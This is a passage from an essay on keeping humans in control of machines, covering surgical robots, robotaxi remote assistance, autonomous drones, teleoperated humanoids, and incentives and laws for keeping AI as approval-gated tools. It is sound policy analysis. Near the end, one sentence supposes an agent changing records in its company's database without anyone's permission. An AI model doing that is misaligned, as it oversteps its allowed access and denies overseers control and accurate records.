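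Doctors have also treated blocked heart arteries remotely. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, describe a first study in patients with the operator about 20 miles away, and a transatlantic test that had not yet involved patients. They want secure, high-capacity connections, and local staff who know when and how to intervene. A remote surgeon can bring expertise to a hospital that lacks it, but the hospital still needs its own team beside the patient to take over if the connection fails during an operation.

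So delay gives surgeons much less reason to hand over control than it gave the engineers of space machines.

### Ten thousand operations a day

Intuitive's chief executive, Dave Rosa, said in October 2026 that surgeons were performing more than 10,000 da Vinci procedures a day (Bannon, 2026, *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Nearly 7,000 customers in more than 70 countries used the system in the third quarter. The company's revenue rose 22% from a year earlier to just over $3 billion. Its profit was $522.8 million after a $450 million charge for a legal settlement (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Intuitive Surgical Inc. Reports Fall In Q3 Profit*).

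Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) says that robots are used in almost a quarter of American operations. This figure may be too high. Yee and colleagues cite a national sample from 2012 to 2019 in which robots were used in 24.2% of minimally invasive abdominal operations on hospital inpatients, a much narrower group.

Hospitals buy the da Vinci because it gives surgeons better control of their instruments than ordinary keyhole surgery does. It doesn't save on surgeons' wages, because a surgeon can operate only one robot at a time, which is a fan-out of 1 by Olsen and Goodrich's measure. The surgeon also needs assistants beside the patient.

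Speed also matters less than in Gwern's example of high-frequency trading. Intuitive had about 13,200 systems installed, including its Ion robots for examining the lungs, so the average da Vinci does roughly one operation a day. A faster operator would not necessarily fit in a second operation, because each patient also needs an anaesthetic, preparation and a bed.

Intuitive Surgical earns about $1,860 from instruments and accessories for each da Vinci procedure. It therefore has a strong financial incentive to increase the number of procedures, but no obvious reason to care whether a person or a program controls the arms.

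### What the American regulator has cleared

For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the robots on their own five-level scale, on which Level 1 is the least autonomous.

| Level | What the robot does | Number of robots | Number with clinical test data |
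|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Acts with greater independence, up to full autonomy | 0 | None |

The count gives the da Vinci the same weight as a robot that few hospitals own. Direct control by surgeons would have an even larger share if the count were of operations rather than robot models.

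The data from Lee and colleagues only weakly support the trend they see towards greater autonomy. The FDA first cleared two of the three Level 3 robots in 2011 and the other in 2015, so no new robot reached that level in the next eight years. There was some growth at Level 2, from one robot before 2017 to four.

More recent evidence suggests that little has changed. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgical robots remain almost entirely at Level 1, though it gives no new count. According to UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now*, the roboticist Michael Yip argued in July 2025 that other robots had become much more autonomous over the previous year but surgical robots had not.

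### Why bone and hair came first

The Level 3 robots do very different jobs. TSolution One shapes bone for knee and hip replacements, ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants, and Mona Lisa positions a needle guide for prostate biopsies.

A scan shows the shape of a leg bone precisely, and once the surgeon has fixed the leg in place, the bone keeps that shape except where the robot cuts it. A plan made before the operation therefore remains accurate during it. A gallbladder, by contrast, shifts with every breath, changes shape when an instrument pulls it, and may bleed over the part the surgeon needs to see.

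Hair follicles are soft, but they lie at the surface, where a camera can track them. The robot repeats nearly the same small movement many times, and damaging one follicle does not endanger the patient. The Oak Ridge plan similarly gave a robot the repetitive work of exchanging identical bottles and left people to repair the leaks.

Yang and colleagues expect procedures inside blood vessels to follow soon. X-ray images show the vessels as a network of routes, and the doctor mostly pushes, pulls and twists a wire while watching a screen. These movements are much simpler than cutting and stitching and depend less on touch. The hardest part of removing a clot from the brain is steering the wire to it, so Yang and colleagues would automate that first and leave local staff the easy job of entering the vessel.

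Existing catheter robots have sold poorly. Many are remote-controlled versions of ordinary catheters, thin tubes that doctors pass through blood vessels. They make the doctor more comfortable but add time and expense without clearly helping the patient. Yang and colleagues conclude that remote control alone can't justify the cost of such a robot, and that it needs some autonomy. The da Vinci sold better because it improved the surgeon's own work. An AI that only slowed its user down by asking for approval would have the same problem as the catheter robots.

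### Rules that favour the surgeon

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, surgeons directly and continuously control all the machines it has cleared. On this view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. The term describes the da Vinci well but TSolution One poorly, because that robot cuts the bone while the surgeon watches.

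American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the FDA places surgical robots in the middle one, Class II. Most makers use the 510(k) procedure, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can usually do this without a clinical trial. The line of surgical robots goes back to AESOP, a camera-holding arm that the FDA cleared in 1993.

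This procedure favours machines that resemble older ones. The maker of a new surgeon-controlled arm can compare it with many earlier devices, but the maker of a fully autonomous surgical robot would have none to use. Lee and colleagues report speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots would go into Class III, where review is strictest, takes much longer and costs much more.

But the rules have not prevented autonomy, since all three Level 3 robots went through 510(k). Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which makers compare each new device with a slightly simpler one, and many small changes add up to a quite different device. The procedure may therefore allow robots to become autonomous gradually, even though it discourages a sudden jump.

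Liability gives makers another reason to leave decisions to surgeons. If a surgeon makes a bad cut, the patient will probably sue the surgeon or the hospital, and the maker mainly has to worry about claims about defects, warnings and training. If the robot chose the cut, the maker could expect more of the blame. The Level 2 and 3 robots limit this risk by having the surgeon review the automated actions and decide which to carry out.

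Professional rules have the same effect. Only licensed doctors may perform surgery, and hospitals decide which of them may use a robot. The FDA regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine largely to the profession. Lee and colleagues note a concern that a robot that made its own decisions would be practising medicine, and that medical societies would then have to help decide how to evaluate it.

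### A program at the da Vinci's controls

In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical published SRT-H, a program that operates a da Vinci by itself. They tested it on the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and then cuts a duct and an artery. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot operated on a live pig in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan.

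*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how researchers trained SRT-H. People operated the da Vinci on 34 tissue samples from dead pigs, working through 17 steps, while the researchers recorded about 17 hours of video and arm movements. Annotators then labelled each step, such as grabbing the gallbladder. Where the operator had corrected a movement, the annotators added an instruction describing the correction, such as moving the right arm to the right.

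The program learned from these recordings by imitation. If o is what the cameras showed at a given moment and a is what the operator did next, training adjusts a program π to make the total error

Σ ‖π(o) − a‖²

as small as possible over all the recorded moments. This is a simplified version of the method, which has a well-known weakness. A small error can take the robot into a position that no demonstration contains, where it has nothing to copy, and its next error may be larger.

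SRT-H reduces this problem by dividing the work between two neural networks. Every three seconds, a planner uses the five latest images from the main camera to generate an instruction in ordinary language, either for the next step or for correcting a mistake. The other network turns that instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. The planner was right about the next step 97% of the time and about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction only 70% of the time, but it could choose again three seconds later. People could also correct the robot by speaking to it.

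*SRT-H* (Finn, 2025) reports that the program succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the final test, without human intervention in the surgery itself. It paused while people loaded new clips and changed its tools, as a nurse would for a surgeon. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

Eight successes are impressive, but they are too few to measure rare failures. A robot that failed on one gallbladder in four would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). American hospitals remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even one serious failure in a thousand would injure about 700 people a year. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 operations without a failure, and the patients would have to be alive, so that the robot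 had to cope with breathing and bleeding.

### How operators train their replacement

A da Vinci's computer processes every movement the surgeon makes as a set of numbers, and the camera shows what she saw when she made it. The mechanical arms in early hot cells left no record of the operator's movements. Yee and colleagues point out that a remote-controlled robot records the surgeon's movements as a by-product, whereas ordinary keyhole surgery leaves only the video. Remote operation therefore produces the examples a program needs to learn the same work. Developers train household robots on demonstrations in much the same way.

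The demonstrators may not have to be surgeons. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) mentions university surgeons, but *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* says a trained research assistant operated the da Vinci to produce SRT-H's training data. If so, a laboratory can record basic skills without taking surgeons from their patients.

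The largest open collection of such recordings, Open-H-Embodiment, contains 780 hours from 20 kinds of robot and more than 50 institutions. The collection that had been standard for over a decade held only three hours. Some of the new recordings show complete operations on patients. Developers also use the recordings to train simulators, in which they can test a surgical program without a patient. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) describes a simulator that got half its training examples from the Versius, a commercial robot that surgeons control remotely.

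If each da Vinci procedure involved an hour at the console, commercial surgery would produce 10,000 hours of recordings every day, about 13 times the open collection. Researchers can't freely use these recordings because they need ethical approval, have to protect patients' privacy, and often work with robots whose makers restrict access to the data. These obstacles would be lower for a maker than for an outside laboratory, so the companies that profit most from remote operation may be in the best position to automate it.

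More data has not yet solved the problem. Nelson and colleagues used their collection to train GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots. It completed an entire suturing test in 25% of trials, while the other models they tried never did. When Yee and colleagues tested GR00T-H on a simulated appendix operation, it never closed an instrument on the tissue.

### Live animals

Yee and colleagues did better with a smaller program trained for one operation. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 135 minutes of demonstrations, 849 in all, on four live rabbits. Their robot then tried to remove the appendix of four other rabbits and succeeded in three. In the fourth, a safety mechanism stopped an arm before the program had made any movement, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

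The surgeon still decided when to start each phase of the operation, such as lifting the appendix or cutting it, by pressing a key. She had to do this because the network meant to recognise the phase matched her judgement only 24.6% of the time. She could also take back control at any moment. SRT-H's planner had recognised its steps very reliably, but on dead tissue in a laboratory. Yee and colleagues also found that practice on dead rabbits helped their program only when they had few recordings from live ones. Recordings of real operations may therefore be much more valuable than laboratory demonstrations.

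Each instrument has to pivot around its entry point without straining the surrounding tissue. Under the program's control, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres from that point, well within the 5-millimetre safety limit. All the errors above that limit that day happened while a person was controlling the robot. The program controlled the instruments for only 66 seconds in total, so this doesn't show that it was safer than a surgeon.

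People kept full control of the humanoid robots in a trial published in *Nature* in July 2026. Surgeons at the University of California San Diego used commercially available humanoids holding ordinary keyhole instruments to remove the gallbladders of live pigs. American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) describes one procedure in which a humanoid worked beside a human surgeon and another in which a surgeon controlled two humanoids from a distance. The humanoids were slower than standard surgical robots and sometimes needed recalibrating, and the researchers think clinical use is years away.

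According to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, a person controlled every movement. That is why such new machines could operate on a living animal. The surgeon already knew how to deal with breathing and bleeding, so the engineers only had to build hands that could follow hers. SRT-H had to learn the surgery as well, and its test involved neither breathing nor bleeding. Remote control is often the quickest way to put new hardware to use, and each operation can yield recordings for a later program to learn from.

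### A quarter of a century without a rival

The da Vinci shows that a robot can be very profitable and stay under human control for decades, even with millions of uses and competing manufacturers. It is stronger evidence of this than the hot cells are. Hospitals paid for a machine that made the surgeon better at her job, so customers don't always see a person at the controls as a temporary inconvenience.

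As with the hot cells, this history is weaker evidence that people will keep control once a capable autonomous alternative exists, because for nearly all of that time there wasn't one. Medical rules matter, but the Level 3 robots suggest that they were not the main obstacle to automation. Once machines could shape bone or harvest hair, the FDA cleared them. The rules still kept a person responsible, but they let surgeons switch from moving the instrument to reviewing the plan and watching.

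The same could happen with gallbladder surgery if programs like SRT-H become reliable in living patients. Intuitive is already changing its prices because cost limits the use of robots in common operations for benign conditions, and Nelson and colleagues cite a projected shortage of 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons in the United States by 2036. A program that did the routine parts of an operation could help with both cost and the shortage, especially if it let one surgeon supervise several operations.

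The surgeon would then get less practice, which Bainbridge worried would happen to operators of automated plants. For one type of repair to the heart's mitral valve, Yang and colleagues report that doctors' results improve markedly after about 50 cases and are still improving at 200. They hope that partly autonomous robots will let less experienced doctors perform almost as well as experts. But if the patient starts to bleed, a doctor who has only watched repairs may have to finish the operation herself.

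## Cars, drones and humanoid robots: remote operation as a stage

Cars are already more autonomous than surgical robots. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though remote staff still help when a car can't determine how to proceed. Many armed drones and humanoid robots still depend on a remote operator for most of their work, but their makers are trying to make them more autonomous.

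### Steering a car or answering its questions

In remote driving, a person far from the car steers, brakes and accelerates while watching video from its cameras. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and requests help from a person in confusing situations. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance to a dispatcher advising a truck driver about an unusual road closure. Aurora makes driverless trucks, and its staff cannot steer them. A truck follows their suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and it pulls over if it needs an answer and nobody responds.

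Waymo's robotaxis work similarly. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote agents don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, an agent answers, and the car decides whether to use the answer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, Waymo said that agents answer in seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an answer arrives.

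Waymo's remote human agent proposes an answer and the car makes the decision, which reverses the roles in a directed tool, where the AI proposes an action and needs a person's approval. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, even as a stage towards this arrangement. Before its cars drove alone, people sat behind the wheel.

Some competitors keep a step that looks more like approval. When a Motional car meets strange traffic controls, it stops and sends its remote staff a proposed plan, which they can approve or replace. The car still won't carry out a plan if it detects something in the way.

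The engineer Phil Koopman doubts that the line between advising and driving is so clear. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* points out that a car can be in charge of the driving while a person performs part of it. An incident described in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, supports him. A federal investigation found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The agent did not touch the car's controls, but the agent's answer influenced what the car did. All seven companies in Markey's inquiry had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

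### When Tesla's staff take the wheel

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company calls this a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for somebody to reach it. The operator can take over only when the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and can't drive faster than 10 miles per hour.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. One car went over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, another hit a construction barricade at 9, and the third struck a hidden tree stump at 2. By November, Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) had counted five such crashes in federal data.

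Companies file crash reports only after crashes, so the reports leave out remote interventions that went well, and Tesla doesn't disclose how many there were. That is why every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, a pattern Electrek finds telling. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, adds that more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox contain no crash of this kind, as we would expect, since staff at those companies don't drive the cars remotely. The five crashes show that a person who takes over a stuck car can make things worse, but not how often this happens.

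Delay is one reason to keep remote driving slow. Messages between a Waymo car and the company's American agents take about 150 milliseconds one way. If a remote driver had the same delay in both directions, her response to a camera image would reach the car about 0.3 seconds after the image was taken, plus her reaction time. In 0.3 seconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and almost 9 metres at 65. Markey's report cites research suggesting that remote driving becomes dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. Remote assistance tolerates longer delays because the car still brakes and steers itself.

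Tesla may come to depend more on remote recovery. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, says that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a few cars that have no fixed steering wheel or pedals. A police officer who finds one blocking a road can't simply get in and move it.

The German company Vay has built a business on remote driving itself. In Las Vegas, where it began commercial service in 2024, a remote driver brings an empty rental car to the customer, who drives it herself, and a remote driver takes it away when she has finished. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads under a trial regulation since December 2025.

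### What the remote worker costs

To spend less on remote workers, an employer needs each one to serve more cars. Vay can do this without automating anything. If a remote driver takes 10 minutes to deliver a car from a depot, the customer keeps it for an hour, and a remote driver takes another 10 minutes to return it, the car needs a remote driver for only 20 minutes out of every 80. One driver could then serve up to four cars, provided no two needed driving at the same time.

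In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. It keeps its actual operating ratio confidential, but 43 overstates the workload because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The company also reported more than four million miles of driving a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 were moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. In 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant per 15 to 20 driverless cars.

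A remote worker who costs w per hour and serves N cars adds w/N to each car's hourly running cost. The table uses a w of $30.

| Arrangement | Cars per worker | Cost per car per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A remote driver for every trip | 1 | $30.00 |
| Remote delivery, as in the rental example | 4 | $7.50 |
| Cruise in 2023 | 15 to 20 | $1.50 to $2.00 |
| Waymo, counting cars in motion | 23 | $1.30 |
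| Waymo, counting the whole fleet | 43 | $0.70 |

Going from one car per worker to two saves $15 per car per hour, while going from 23 to 46 saves only 65 cents. When a worker only answers occasional questions, most of the saving comes from the first few cars added per worker, so a company that has reached Waymo's ratio has little financial reason to remove its last few workers. It can afford to keep them for safety, or just to stop cars from blocking the road. In Gwern's calculation about speed, by contrast, the gain from removing the person grows as the machine gets faster.

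The companies are reducing the need for remote assistance. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026, because its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how far the total fell. Motional also uses the plans its staff have reviewed as training data, which it says is meant to reduce the need for assistance. Its remote workers are therefore training software to do their work, and surgeons who operate da Vinci robots may be doing the same.

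A ratio that works on average can still fail when one event leaves many cars needing help at once. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymos. Waymo explained at the time that its cars sometimes asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights, and that the requests piled up. If 1,600 cars each send one request to 70 agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits more than 11 minutes. A company that runs thousands of copies of the same AI agent could have the same trouble if they all stopped for approval at once.

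### What the Senate inquiry found

Markey asked the seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and none would say. Several called the figure a trade secret. The public therefore can't tell whether a driverless car requests help once a day or once a mile, which matters a great deal for judging how autonomous it is. Markey treats the secrecy as a sign that the cars may rely heavily on people. That may be right, but a company whose cars rarely need help might also want to hide the figure from competitors.

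Working conditions vary too. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence but not an American one, and messages to and from them take about 250 milliseconds. Waymo says its American staff handle the most complicated situations.

In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called for a federal investigation and promised a bill on where remote workers may be located, how much delay is acceptable, and what companies must report. California has moved faster, and *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), announces state rules on licences, permits and training that cover both remote drivers and remote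 assistants. The rules also let the DMV restrict where a company's cars may go.

### Back behind the wheel

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways over two incidents (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May after similar mistakes, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July.

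After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo has therefore brought people back into the car rather than putting them at a remote desk. A remote assistant who responds only to a car's requests can't correct a mistake the car hasn't detected. Because video arrives with a delay, a remote driver at freeway speed would see the road as it looked several metres earlier.

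Waymo's general safety record did not prevent the ban. By the company's figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. Walford cites a less favourable analysis from Hunter College, in which Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Even if Waymo's figure is more reliable, the DMV was asking only whether the cars could recognise a road crew. A system that is safer than people on average can still need a person in some situations.

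A serious accident can end a robotaxi business. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and California suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers in its cars, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis before the end of that year.

### Drones that lose their link

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually wears goggles that show the view from its camera, and she steers it by radio until it hits something. This is teleoperation in the strictest sense. The enemy tries to break the connection with jammers, which transmit noise on the drone's frequencies so that it can't pick out the pilot's commands or she loses the picture. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends towards its target, so the pilot is most likely to lose control in the last few seconds, when she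 most needs to steer accurately.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of the causes. Skilled pilots were also scarce, since they take time to train and each can fly only one drone at a time.

One response is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot flies it towards the target and marks the object to hit, and software then steers the drone towards that object even if the link fails. Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defence minister of Ukraine, told Reuters in October 2024 that Ukrainian manufacturers already offered several dozen AI systems for drones. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that such systems raised the success rate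 from 10–20% to 70–80%.

If each drone succeeds with probability p, an army needs an average of 1/p drones for each hit, which is nearly seven at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. The same pilots could therefore make about five times as many hits. Bondar's figures probably overstate the gain, because results in battle vary with the weather, the target and the jamming, and the people who supply such figures often benefit from high ones. But even a much smaller gain would matter to an army that is short of pilots.

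Optical fibre lets an operator control a drone despite radio jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the operator's commands and the video, which stays clear even when the drone is behind a hill. Russian forces used these drones widely from 2024, and Ukrainian forces adopted them too. The cable adds weight, limits the range, and can snag or break. It also doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight.

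A pilot who steers a drone through a cable can turn it away at the last second if she sees that the target vehicle is an ambulance. If a drone loses its link and completes the attack by itself, a person has still chosen the target but can no longer call it off, even though the autonomous part of the flight may last only a few seconds.

Fibre drones show that an organisation under extreme competitive pressure will sometimes pay to keep the operator if the problem is the connection and a better one is available. They are weaker evidence that it will keep the operator on principle, since armies chose the cable because it worked and developed autonomous guidance at the same time.

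### Humanoid robots and the people behind them

Remote control can make a humanoid robot seem far more capable than it is. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event while people helped them remotely. After that, viewers began to ask whether a person was controlling the robot in each new video. When Tesla showed Optimus practising kung fu in 2025, Elon Musk wrote that it was AI and not teleoperated.

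The company 1X was more open about its operators. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a household robot priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. It said NEO would do some chores by itself, and that owners could book a 1X employee to do others by controlling the robot through a headset. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried a NEO before the launch, a person operated it for every task she saw. Putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. If a person would take 40 seconds to do that by hand, the operator took between seven and eight times as long, which is close to the usual ratio in hot cells.

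1X can't rely on operators for long at this price. If an operator costs $20 per hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours, which is less than an hour a day, and leaves nothing for the robot itself. The sessions make more sense as a way to collect training data. Chief executive Bernt Børnich told Stern that the company could not improve the product without data from its customers' homes. Early buyers therefore pay for the robot and also help develop it by letting it practise chores such as washing dishes.

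Robots can do without an operator more easily in factories than in homes. Figure, another American company, said in November 2025 that its robots had autonomously loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Putting similar parts into the same fixture thousands of times resembles the exchange of sample bottles that Oak Ridge assigned to a robot in the 1980s. Homes are harder because they have no standard racks, and objects such as cups are not always in the same place.

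Teleoperation may not even last as a way of teaching robots. Tesla used to train Optimus partly on recordings of workers in motion-capture suits and headsets. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Tesla was switching to video of people doing the tasks by hand, which is easier to collect in large amounts. If video works well enough, a robot maker could skip much of the period of human operation.

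### A stranger in the kitchen

To control a home robot, a remote operator has to see inside the customer's home, where she may notice medicines, letters, children, or what somebody is wearing. 1X says that an operator can't connect without the owner's permission, that lights on the robot show when an operator is connected, and that the owner can blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits. These measures are sensible, but they protect the owner better than anybody else. A guest hasn't given permission and may not know what the lights mean. Blurring also doesn't remove the recording, which the company wants to keep for training.

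Automating a home robot would remove the remote operator, but not necessarily the camera or the recordings. It should therefore satisfy people who object mainly to being watched by a stranger, but not those who object to a company keeping video of their bedrooms.

The labour objection to remote control is that it lets employers buy physical work wherever wages are lowest. In Japanese convenience stores, robots already stock drinks mostly by themselves, and workers in Manila take over when one drops a bottle. Rest of World reported in 2025 that each worker watched about 50 robots and earned between $250 and $315 a month. The job is safer than many kinds of manual work, and people in the Philippines may be glad to have it. But a store can use remote workers to avoid paying Japanese wages, and the workers' corrections provide data that could make them unnecessary, usually without giving them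 a share of its value.

If a remote worker operating a household robot breaks a vase or injures a child, the customer may not know who was in control at the time, and the worker may be in a country whose courts the customer can't easily use.

### Why operators leave and why some stay

Remote operation faces different pressures in each field. Wages matter most for taxis and household robots, because one operator per machine would cost about as much as a driver or a cleaner. Signal delay rules out remote driving at high speed but has little effect on a robot that loads a dishwasher. For drones, the main problem is losing the connection to the pilot, followed by a shortage of pilots. Competition adds to the pressure in every field, especially in war, where the other side adapts within months.

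Accidents have pushed in the other direction mainly where somebody outside the company had the power to act. The DMV could ban Waymo from freeways because the cars need its permission and drive in public, where people see the accidents. No such regulator reviews a failed drone attack, and a customer whose robot breaks a plate will probably just complain to its maker. Software agents are closer to household robots, since many of their mistakes happen on private computers where no outsider can see them.

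NEO still has human operators because nobody has managed to automate their work. Vay's use of remote drivers is more of a choice. The drivers deliver cars to customers who are willing to drive themselves, so Vay avoids the enormous expense of teaching a car to handle every street with a passenger inside. But Vay has also said it wants to add autonomous functions gradually, starting with the driving its remote staff now do.

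## Could rules, liability or agreements hold the path?

Vay can keep its remote drivers as long as no rival offers a cheaper car that drives itself. Any company that keeps its AI as a directed tool faces a similar risk, because a competitor may let an agent do the same work with fewer staff. To last, directed tools may therefore need outside support, such as a law, the threat of lawsuits, or an agreement between rivals.

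### Two firms and one temptation

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same service, and each has to choose between directed tools and agents. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps directed tools | B deploys agents |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps directed tools | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A deploys agents | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps tools, A gets 4 by deploying agents and 3 by keeping tools. If B deploys agents, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by keeping tools. A therefore gains 1 by deploying agents whatever B does, and B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both deploy agents and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept tools.

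A penalty of more than 1 for deploying agents reverses the result. If the penalty is 1.5, a firm that deploys agents alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping its tools. A firm that deploys agents alongside its rival gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by keeping its tools. Both firms therefore keep their tools, and neither pays the penalty. But if the penalty applies only to A, B still deploys agents and A gets 1, the worst result in the original table.

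To derive these payoffs, suppose each firm starts with 3. Agents make a firm more productive, which is worth 2. If its rival has no agents, the firm also takes customers worth 0.5 from the rival. But each firm's agents do 3 units of harm, for example through accidents that damage public trust in the whole industry, and the two firms share this harm equally. A firm that deploys alone then gets 3 + 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 4, and its rival gets 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. If both deploy, neither takes customers from the other, and each gets 3 + 2 − 3 = 2.

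The most important assumption is that agents cause shared harm. Without it, both firms would get 5 from using agents, and competition would spread a better product. Someone who thinks agents are nearly harmless therefore has no reason to see a dilemma here.

The game also changes if each firm has to pay for all the harm its own agents do. A firm that deploys alone then gets 3 + 2 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from tools. If its rival has already deployed, it gets 2 from agents and 2.5 from tools. Tools are better either way, so both firms keep them without any further penalty. If agents later improved until each firm's did only 1 unit of harm, both firms would deploy them and get 4 each. This is an advantage over a permanent ban, because making the deployer pay discourages agents only while they do more harm than they are worth.

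In practice, much of the harm falls on customers and strangers. If all of it did, both firms would get 5 from agents while the public lost 6. The firms would then have good reason to oppose a penalty, whereas firms in a real prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds them both.

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a rule because they compete repeatedly. Suppose each firm sticks with tools until the other deploys agents, then deploys its own permanently. A firm that deploys first gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, so a patient firm will hold back. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and a head start isn't permanent. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agree to withhold a product.

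Most restraint in AI is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions that had begun to turn such practices into law. To change competitive incentives, a law would have to apply to agents but not to directed tools, which requires distinguishing the two. It would also have to be hard to satisfy by having a person just click "approve", and to apply to competitors abroad.

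### A few lines of code

Tallinn's "master" program is a problem for any law that regulates what developers sell, because a developer can sell a model that only answers questions and a customer can add the loop that makes it an agent in an afternoon.

The word "agent" is used too loosely to help a court much. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues found that people in AI used it for everything from programs that respond to a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. A law that relied on the label would cover some harmless chatbots, and a company could escape it by renaming its product.

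Lawmakers could instead base the rules on how people use a system, and hold whoever runs the loop responsible for deploying an agent. Investigators could usually tell from the records after an accident whether a person had approved the action. An inspector would have trouble checking for approval beforehand, because a user can change a setting and let a coding assistant that used to ask for approval run without it.

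Lawmakers could also regulate an action regardless of what kind of system proposed it. European payment law already does something similar. A bank must generally confirm an online payment with two independent proofs that the customer authorised it, such as a password and a code sent to her phone, whether a person or a program filled the shopping cart. The rule is enforceable because the bank controls the payment and keeps a record. But it has exceptions for small and recurring payments, and a customer can defeat it by giving her agent access to both the password and the phone.

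This seems the most workable place for a legal line, but it covers only actions that have to pass through a gatekeeper, such as a payment through a bank. An agent can change blank answers to "yes" in its own company's database without anyone else's permission.

### What Article 14 requires

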